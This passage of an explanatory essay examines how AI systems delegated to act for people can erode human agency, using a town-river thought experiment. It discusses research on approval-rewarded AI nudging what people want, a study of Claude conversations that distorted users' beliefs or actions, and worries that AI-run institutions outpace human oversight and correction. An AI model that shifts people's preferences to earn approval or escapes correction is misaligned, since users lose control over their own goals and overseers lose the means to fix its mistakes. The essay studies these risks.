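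Realized success has the same weakness, as with the girl who never hoped for more than a job in a shop. It can even rise while nothing improves. Suppose the resident values ten things about the river and the agency provides the seven that are easiest to measure, so her realized success is 70 percent. Over the years the river stays the same, but she stops thinking about the other three things, which include the sound of the weir and the chance to swim after dark. She then has everything she wants, and her realized success rises to 100 percent.

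Playing a part offers some protection, because people who work on the river have more chances to notice what it lacks. But the protection is incomplete, since the girl may have worked hard for her job.

Giving up a goal isn't always a loss either. Few people regret no longer wanting to darn their own socks. A rough test is whether the goal returns when it becomes possible again. If a visiting child asks why nobody swims in the river and the resident realises she would love to, she had adapted to the agency's limits. If the idea doesn't appeal to her, she has probably just changed her mind. The test misses people who have adapted so thoroughly that they no longer recognise what they gave up.

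### An AI system that changes what people want

An AI system can also change people's goals. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system which does exactly what people intend may still leave them with less control over their lives. If developers reward a system when people approve of its results, it can earn the reward by solving a hard problem or by leading people to want something easier. It can do either without deceiving anyone or seeking power.

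Their definition of agency looks to the future. A person's agency is the sum of the values of all the goals open to her, where the value of a goal depends on how much it would contribute to her well-being and on whether she can achieve it:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*gₙ*)

Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI system score each action by adding the approval it expects for the action to this sum as it would stand afterward, then choose the action with the highest score. They worry that a big gain in one goal could hide the complete loss of another, so when a goal's value has shrunk, they multiply that value by a penalty factor.

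The formula fails in that case. Suppose the neighbour's clean river is worth 4, because the volunteers will only partly succeed, and his volunteer cleanup is worth 5, for a total of 9. If an AI system cleans the river alone, the river rises to 10 and the cleanup falls to 0, for a total of 10. The penalty doesn't change this total, because it multiplies the value of the cleanup, which is already zero. Subtracting a penalty in proportion to the loss would work better. At half a point for each point lost, the total would fall to 7.5, below 9, and the system would have a reason to leave him his cleanup.

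They also simulated a person repeatedly choosing among four options that paid equally well on average. When only random outside influences changed how much she valued each option, she kept choosing all four about equally often over 10,000 steps. Then they added an AI system that recommended whichever option it thought she valued most and slightly raised its value to her. Each nudge was one two-hundredth the size of the random influences, but by the end she was choosing a single option almost every time. Random influences push in both directions and partly cancel, while 10,000 nudges towards one option would add up to as much as fifty random changes in the same direction.

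The simulated person also earned much more than she had without the AI system, so an outcome theorist could call this a success. She earned more because the nudges had raised the value of the option she was left with. That is an improvement if she has discovered something good, but not if she has merely become easier to please, and the simulation can't show which happened.

The result also depends heavily on Mitelut and colleagues' assumption that the system could change what the person values and that nothing would counteract the change. Real people get bored, talk to friends who choose differently, and sometimes resent advice. Mitelut and colleagues concede that their proposals are only high-level, and that calculating an action's effects on everyone's future agency may be intractable. As a practical substitute, they suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.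 That check would flag an AI agent that had families evicted, but not one that gradually led a town to stop caring about swimming.

### What people do with a chatbot

There is now some evidence from real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

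To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A smaller model discarded those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard with only four levels, since a model that always mistook "mild" for "moderate" would meet it.

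A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment:

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort her value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort her actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that she had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
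| Signs that she had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

The last figure is about 270 conversations in the sample. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had delegated a goal, such as making up after a quarrel, and didn't get what they wanted.

The rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues think the true ones are probably higher, because they could count regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The problem was also more common in areas where people's own values matter most. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. But people also regret messages that their friends helped them write, and without a comparison group the researchers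 couldn't tell whether AI help leads to more regret.

The study can't show whether people's goals shrink over years, because the researchers examined each conversation separately. Their trend data came from more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

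In those ratings, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. So users marked Claude down for harm they had noticed, but were usually still pleased when they had come to believe something false.

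### Whether an AI system could keep up

A defender of delegation can reply that all this describes flawed systems, and that a well-aligned one would notice that the resident had become interested in eels and change its plans. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with the competition. If every resident had a delegate as capable as the agency's own system, the delegates would check the agency's figures even if no resident could read them.

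To keep outcomes matching people's goals without their part, an AI system has to learn what people want from something it hasn't distorted. Approval ratings don't meet this condition, because people also approve of conversations that have misled them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use in training to score answers by how much people would like them. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often such answers appeared. Training on those scores alone probably wouldn't remove the problem.

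Updating an AI system on people's goals can even make things worse. In one version of the simulation, a system that had only the person's initial values narrowed her choices less than one that kept learning. The learning system used the effects of its own nudges as evidence of what she wanted. A fixed limit on how far the system could change any option's value preserved her choices even better, but this follows almost directly from imposing the limit.

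A better system would therefore need to limit its influence as well as follow people's wishes. It could ask the resident each year what she would like from the river if nothing were too difficult, remind her of what she said last time, and tell her which wishes it had dropped. Her goals could then hardly shrink without her noticing. But this only works if she gives the questions some thought, so she would still have a part, though it could be small.

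### Depending on other people's work

People already depend safely on institutions they don't run, such as the ones that supply their tap water. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about skills. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered, because she can still get where she wants to go. They don't regard deference as bad in itself either. A doctor controls what medicines a patient can get and much of what she knows about her illness, but whether this disempowers her depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interests.

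These examples show that most people need not take part in most things. They are weaker evidence that nobody needs to, because people run all these institutions and other people can punish the ones who run them. Doctors answer to colleagues, regulators and courts, and they fall ill themselves. Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because governments there have to face voters and newspapers. Most of those voters never organised any relief, but the outcome depended on their power to punish a government that let people starve. An AI-run agency could be just as safe if somebody had the same power over it.

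Perhaps only a few people need to do this. A dozen auditors can protect thousands of shareholders, and a handful of anglers may be enough to notice dead fish. The resident's realized success would then depend on someone's instrumental success, but not necessarily the resident's own. This is probably the best reply to the first worry, and it suits people who would rather spend their time on other things.

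Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such oversight would work in an economy run largely by AI, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would also lose out to those that didn't. This applies much more to financial markets than to rivers, where changes take weeks and anyone can take a sample. But a company can win over a group of twelve people more easily than twelve thousand, and recruits who understand the work become hard to find when nobody does it for a living. The auditors can tell the agency that it has missed its target, but they can't do other people's thinking for them, so they can't discover on the resident's behalf that she cares about eels.

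### The river after ten years

Suppose the pessimists are right. In the first year, the agency clears the river, and the volunteers who used to test the water disband. In the third year, the council's only water chemist retires and nobody replaces her. In the fifth year, a company that pays more tax than all the households combined asks to cool its data centre with river water every summer. The agency's target is clear water, so it agrees, and the river becomes too shallow for swimming. In the seventh year, some residents complain, but none of them can check the agency's figures, and the council asks the agency's own system for advice. By the tenth year, most people have stopped thinking about swimming, and 95 percent say in a survey that they are satisfied with the river.

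On the optimists' assumptions, the town starts the same way, but the agency asks residents every year what they want to do at the river and tells them what it can't provide. Twelve residents, chosen by lot and paid for their time, have their own chemist and can veto any change in how the river is used. When the company asks for water, the twelve hear from the parents and the anglers and offer it water only in winter. By the tenth year, most residents have done nothing except answer a few questions each spring. They swim all summer, and 95 percent are satisfied.

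The two sides disagree about how often things go wrong and how likely someone is to fix them. A simple calculation shows how these combine. Suppose the river starts out as the residents want it, and each year there is some chance that it stops being that way. Once it has, there is some chance each year that someone restores it.

| Chance per year of going wrong | Chance per year of being put right | Chance that the river is as residents want after 10 years | After 100 years |
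|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 35% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 0% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 10% | 94% | 91% |

After ten years, a very reliable agency that nobody can correct does about as well as an unreliable one that people usually correct within a year or two. After a century, the reliable agency does much worse because its rare mistakes are permanent. Even a weak means of correction greatly improves its results. The optimists' view therefore doesn't require most residents to take part, but over a long period it requires someone who can correct mistakes. If the agency's mistakes also change what residents want, there may be nobody who asks for a correction, however good the means of making one.

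Residents can't use the satisfaction survey to work out which town they live in, because the results are the same in both. They would learn more by finding out what happened the last time someone asked the agency for something outside its plan.
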